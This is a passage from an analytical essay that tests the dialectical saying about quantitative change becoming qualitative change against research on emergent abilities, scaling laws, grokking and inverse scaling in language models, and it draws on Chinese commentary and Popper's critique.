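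A language model uses "attention" to select which earlier tokens to draw on. Baherwani and colleagues also found that, at the jump, several parts of the attention mechanism had started drawing on the relevant numbers. When they copied those attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it recovered most of the improvement. This is much better evidence for a change of kind than a steep graph, because it identifies a difference in the model before and after the jump.

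*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also found that jumps on two large exams, one of them Chinese, remained under the Brier score once loss had fallen below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks in several continuous measures at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

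A sharp jump can also have gradual causes. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many parts of a model slowly learn to copy earlier patterns, and together they produce a sudden improvement. In grokking, the circuit that solves the puzzles grows gradually while accuracy on new puzzles is still flat. Whether this looks like a leap or steady growth depends on whether researchers measure the accuracy or the circuit.

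Many of the surviving leaps occur while a single model is training, which is the main difficulty they pose for the saying. In those cases the quantity that accumulates is training steps, whereas the usual Chinese example compares a small model with a big one. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models tend to acquire an ability earlier in training and more reliably, which links model size to training steps, but a leap during training does not by itself show a leap from one model size to the next.

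Prediction has improved too. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2025 project in which continuous measures made several standard benchmarks more than 80 per cent predictable from 0.01 per cent of the computation. The project compared 25 collections of training text, so it is more useful for choosing data than for predicting when a leap will come. Barez and colleagues describe a more direct method, in which researchers finetune small models on a task and use the results to predict whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times the computation. This partly answers Tianshi Li's objection, although fourfold is a short range when developers have scaled up by factors of thousands.

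### The gradualist view in China

Li Sun, a deputy department head at the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body, rejects talk of sudden breakthroughs for a different reason. At a finance forum in Guangzhou in September 2026, she said that large models had never advanced like an atomic bomb going off. She argued that AI has developed step by step for 70 years, from hand-written expert rules through machine learning and deep learning to today's models, and that each release shocked people who had not followed this history (凤凰网财经, 2026, *大模型迭代绝非“原子弹式爆发”*).

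Li gave the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose 2025 release people online had called an atomic bomb dropped on the industry. She said specialist institutions had noticed a year earlier that DeepSeek's models were improving far faster than the industry average.

Li's argument is about who is surprised. It differs from the metric-artifact critique because she said nothing about scoring. It also doesn't quite reject the saying. In the report's paraphrase, each technological 跃迁 (leap) builds on the accumulation before it, which is what Chinese pupils learn about quantitative change. And a change people foresee need not be gradual, as when a kettle boils.

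The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by combining many benchmarks into one scale, supports her account of DeepSeek fairly well. DeepSeek-V2 scored 124.6 in May 2024 and V3 scored 133.1 that December. That is a gain of about 13 points a year, when the best models of their type were gaining about six. R1, presumably the release she had in mind, scored 139.7 in January 2025, still below the 142.7 that OpenAI's o1 had scored the month before. People who were watching could see DeepSeek catching up. But R1 scored nearly seven points higher than V3 after less than four weeks, and DeepSeek achieved that gain by training V3's base model to reason, not by building a bigger one.

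The best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. This is good evidence for Li's view that specialists can track progress, but the line begins with a jump. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6, while the best earlier model had scored 130. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the rate of improvement rose by 90 per cent slightly earlier, in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

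The index is also a way of scoring, so whether progress on it looks straight depends on how Epoch AI spaces the points. Sudden gains on separate tasks can average out to a steady overall score. The index also plots scores against dates rather than model size, so a straight line can't show whether there is a threshold in scale.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The earlier trend of 14 points a year would have raised the best score from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June to about 168. The extra six points equal about five months of progress at the old rate. The trend may be getting steeper, or a good model may have arrived a few months early.

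## What the saying assumes about scaling, and how the evidence bears on it

A graph of scores against dates leaves out the quantity whose growth is supposed to lead to the change, and it is not obvious what should replace the dates. For water at a given pressure, temperature alone shows how close it is to boiling. Anyone who applies the saying to language models assumes that they have a similar quantity, that the change comes at a fixed amount of it, and that accumulating it is enough to produce the change. They usually also assume that pointing this out explains the change.

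### One quantity to accumulate

In the early 2020s developers mostly scaled up parameters. They trained GPT-3, with 175 billion, and Google's Gopher, with 280 billion, on the same 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 smaller models to find out whether this was a good use of computation. They fitted a scaling law with separate terms for parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*):

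*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the parameters has to halve the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as the budget increases. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Gopher was trained on about one.

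They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher. According to the formula, Chinchilla did better because its additional text lowered its loss by more than its smaller size raised it. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, limited size adds about 0.05 to Gopher's loss and 0.08 to Chinchilla's, while limited text adds 0.25 to Gopher's and 0.16 to Chinchilla's.

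Parameters are therefore a poor choice for the quantity in the saying, and computation is not quite right either, since these two models used the same amount. Counting tokens as well still leaves out the quality of the text, which is hard to express as a quantity. Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation, partly because Meta had filtered its text better. Developers now often train small models far past the 20-token rule because small models are cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains. Small models can also beat bigger ones from the same developer. In Qwen3-VL, a Chinese family of models that handle images, released in 2025, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.1 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and the 32-billion version scored 67.3. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from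 the developer's own report.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make the same criticism using a comparison with physics. They contrast temperature, which is a single number, with "scale" on a graph of language models, which stands for a huge collection of interdependent words or parameters.

The best candidate for a single quantity is loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI proposed it in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. One of them, Tang Jie, now holds that computation decides intelligence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested each one at several points during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of the text. When they plotted scores on each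 of 12 tests against loss, models of every size fell on the same curve.

On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which means the model gave the right next token a typical probability of about 11 per cent. The four were MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, which are exams, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach a given loss before a large one trained on little, which would explain why the parameter thresholds in Wei and colleagues' table vary so much.

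To answer the metric-artifact critique, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams by the probability the model gave the right option. The curve still bent at the same loss. The Brier score was harder to interpret because it had been improving before the threshold. That early improvement came from the models making fewer confident wrong guesses. Until their loss fell below 2.2, they did no better than 0.75, the Brier score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25 per cent without reading the question.

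This is a good answer, but it supports a more gradual change than a leap. The score doesn't improve until loss falls below the threshold, and then it climbs gradually, whereas water at 100°C turns entirely into steam without getting any hotter. Loss is also a result of training rather than an input, so saying that a model gained an ability because its loss fell is nearly circular. The threshold of 2.2 holds only for one text corpus and one tokenizer. Later training can also add abilities without any further fall in this loss, as it did for DeepSeek's R1.

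Researchers could settle the matter by taking models with different designs and training texts, measuring their loss on one common text, and checking whether those with equal loss have equal abilities. Du and colleagues suggested using a common text but did not try it.

### A fixed threshold

Training is expensive, so researchers usually train one model at each size and read the threshold off the graph. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees its training data.

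In the main experiment, 200 copies at each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size. Suppose it rises from 45 to 55 per cent between one size and the next. The odds of success change only slightly, but the most common outcome changes from failure to success, so someone who trains a single model at each size may well record a leap. Zhao and colleagues got a leap with some seeds and a fairly straight line with others, using the same data and settings.

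Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and the two groups remained, so the scoring rule did not create them. Each model either had learned the method or had not, which counts against Schaeffer and colleagues' argument as well as against a fixed threshold.

Zhao and colleagues found one kind of fixed threshold. Single-layer models of any width never managed the longer sums. Successful copies appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead, two attention heads per layer. Success became possible at these sizes, but most copies succeeded only at larger ones. At sizes in between, a copy might or might not succeed, just as Hegel's undisturbed water may or may not freeze when it is cold enough to do so.

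The evidence from real language models is less direct. Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and retrained 80 copies on news text with 10 per cent exam questions mixed in. Some copies scored close to zero on MMLU because they did not answer in the required format. Others scored 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, or higher. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the copies scored around chance or better. The copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer a multiple-choice question at all, which is a modest qualitative change.

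No developer is going to train 200 copies of a leading model, but one could train a few dozen models at each of several moderate sizes and publish the share that acquire a given ability. If that share rose from almost none to almost all within a narrow range of sizes, the range could fairly be called a threshold.

Grokking raises a different problem, because a model and its score can change at different times. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it grokked the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

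Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, as if on a dial, and adds *a* and *b* by rotating the angle for *a* by the angle for *b*. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is right. It combines the scores for five values of *w*, so that those for wrong answers cancel out. This finding let the researchers measure how much earlier copies of the network relied on the rotations.

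They found that the network first memorised the sums, then gradually built the rotation method, and finally lost the memorised answers. The score jumped during the last stage, by which time the network had already learned to add. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from a finished network, so the measures are better at explaining a jump afterwards than at predicting one.

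### Accumulation as enough

More training steps made the same networks grok only if the training method also included a penalty such as weight decay, which keeps pushing parameters towards zero and so gradually removes memorised answers.

Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, takes a similar view of AI as a whole. In *大数据与计算模型* ("Big data and computing models", 2024), he attributes AI's success essentially to a change in the model of computation, rather than to large computing power "working miracles" (出奇迹, an echo of the slogan 大力出奇迹). The change was from Turing's model, in which a machine follows explicit rules step by step, to neural networks. In *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (2025), he writes that DeepSeek broke the superstition that high computing power and heavy investment were the only way to develop AI.

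Li Guojie calls the emergence of intelligence in machines an important mark of large models, and in his 2025 essay he still supports increasing computing power, provided that developers do so rationally, so he is not an opponent of the saying. His argument also leaves out the decades when researchers had neural networks but no chips fast enough to train large ones. The new model of computation was therefore no more sufficient by itself than computing power was. This history fits Engels's claim that a change of kind needs a change of amount, but not the classroom claim that a change of amount necessarily produces a change of kind.

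Official commentary contains the same tension, sometimes within one article. Yang Jianlei, who wrote in *Hongqi Wengao* that AI is making a leap 从量变到质变, also urges China to stop depending on the Western 暴力美学, or "aesthetics of violence", of piling up computing power and electricity. He warns against 大模型崇拜, "large-model worship", and wants developers to get more intelligence from each unit of resources. He has a practical reason, since he considers China's dependence on others for advanced training chips its main technical bottleneck, and he also calls for a national computing network. His warning is mostly about China's limited resources and its strengths, so it is weak evidence about what more computing power would achieve. It does show that an author can use the saying in a Party journal without recommending accumulation as a policy.

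If accumulation were enough, adding more should at least not make a model worse. In November 2026 the Chinese technology site ITBear reported that larger models had done worse than smaller ones on some visual tasks. It was describing a study by Saxena and colleagues, who gave 29,386 questions about images to each of 19 models from four families, with between 1 billion and 241 billion parameters. They compared every pair of models within a family on each type of question. They counted the larger model as worse on a type if it had at least 20 questions and the smaller model was ahead by at least five.

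They found 375 such cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 per cent. In the most striking case, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL got 84 per cent of a set of jigsaw puzzles right, while the 32-billion-parameter version got 62 per cent. Thirteen types of question produced cases in at least three of the four families, which makes them hard to attribute to one developer's mistake.

Most of the individual cases are weak, though. In one of their examples, a model family's accuracy on the mechanics of materials rises to 62.1 per cent at 38 billion parameters, then falls to 27.6 per cent at 241 billion. Those percentages fit a set of 29 questions, so the number of right answers fell from 18 to 8. With thousands of comparisons, some will favour the smaller model by luck, and ITBear reports that only 16 of the 375 cases remain statistically significant after a correction for this. The larger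 model scored higher in about three-quarters of all comparisons. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models of each family, the smaller one did better by their standard in 9 of 666 comparisons.

Size may not have caused the remaining cases either. Models sold under one name can differ in their training data, later tuning and the component that processes images. Luck in training may matter too. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of size, although the average among successful copies kept rising. A missing basic skill can also distort the comparison. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested whether models read the arrows in software diagrams correctly when the arrows contradict expectations. One family seemed to get worse with size, but several of its models could not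 read arrows reliably even in ordinary diagrams, so their scores are not evidence of how size affects this bias. On a harder version of the test, however, almost every larger model did very badly, including one from a family that had mostly passed the check on ordinary diagrams.

Saxena and colleagues say that training models of several sizes with one fully published recipe would decide the question. This experiment could refute the claim that a larger model is always at least as good as a smaller one. The classroom claim is harder to test, because a believer can always reply that not enough has accumulated yet.

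### The saying as an explanation

The philosopher Karl Popper criticized this kind of reply. In *What Is Dialectic?*, Popper (1940) argued that dialectic is loose enough to fit any course of events, so its followers need never fear that experience will refute it. In *A Dialética Ressuscitada*, Peluso notes that Popper attacked dialectic both as a theory of logic and as a general account of the world, and the law of quantity and quality belongs to the second.

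The objection applies easily to language models. If the next model suddenly gains an ability, that counts as the leap. If it improves slowly, it is still within its measure, and if it doesn't improve, the quantity is still accumulating. Even a decline can pass for a change of kind. The saying fits every outcome because it doesn't specify the threshold or the quality that will appear there, so someone who knows only the saying has no reason to expect one result more than another.

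Popper accused Marxist dialecticians of dismissing every critic as someone who does not understand dialectic. One published reply, *What is Dialectic? Some remarks on Popper's criticism*, calls this sweeping view of them itself dogmatic. That may be fair to the dialecticians, but it doesn't identify any result that the law rules out.

The biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin had a better defence in *The Dialectical Biologist* (1985). They treated the principles of dialectics as reminders of what a narrow approach is likely to miss, rather than as a method for solving particular problems in science. On this view, the saying is advice to watch for points where a growing quantity produces a change in kind. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro used it this way in a 2000 paper on social evolution, with population as the quantity and the structure of a society as what changes. He complained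 that Marx's followers in anthropology had made little use of the idea.

The saying is reasonable advice. A researcher who followed it would look for a minimum number of layers, or for the size at which finetuning stops doing harm, and would find both. But the explanation would come from those findings. Barez and colleagues describe an account of grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, each with its own drawbacks. Its proposers used it to predict "ungrokking", in which further training on too few examples makes a network lose an ability it had already gained, and then observed it. Nobody could have derived that prediction from the saying. To use the saying to make a similar prediction, a commentator would have to name a quantity, a threshold and a new ability before a model is trained, and the result would test only that forecast.

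Krakauer and colleagues offer a stricter way to identify the new quality. In the study of complex systems, they argue, something has emerged when a new and much shorter description of the system becomes possible and still predicts what it will do. Engineers can describe flowing water by its mass and pressure and ignore the individual molecules. Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, of which at least some should be present:

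- a new internal organisation that comes with size
- a sharp transition to a new organisation
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- a new "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities
- the ability to carry over what it learned on one task to others

The list does not include a sudden rise in a test score. A half-written program may do nothing until the programmer adds the last piece and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. Krakauer and colleagues also thought the comparison with water needed care, because water molecules follow simple rules and are not trained, whereas a language model learns a great deal of structure from its training text. They judged the evidence for emergence in language models suggestive but incomplete, mainly because few researchers had looked inside the models.

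Nanda and colleagues did look inside a network, though a tiny one, and their findings come close to meeting this standard. Five rotations describe the finished network so well that replacing its outputs with the formula for those rotations cut the loss on new sums to about a fifth. A network that rotates angles differs in kind from one that has memorised a table of sums, and this difference does not depend on any scoring rule. But this qualitative change happened without a leap, since the rotations took over gradually across thousands of training steps.
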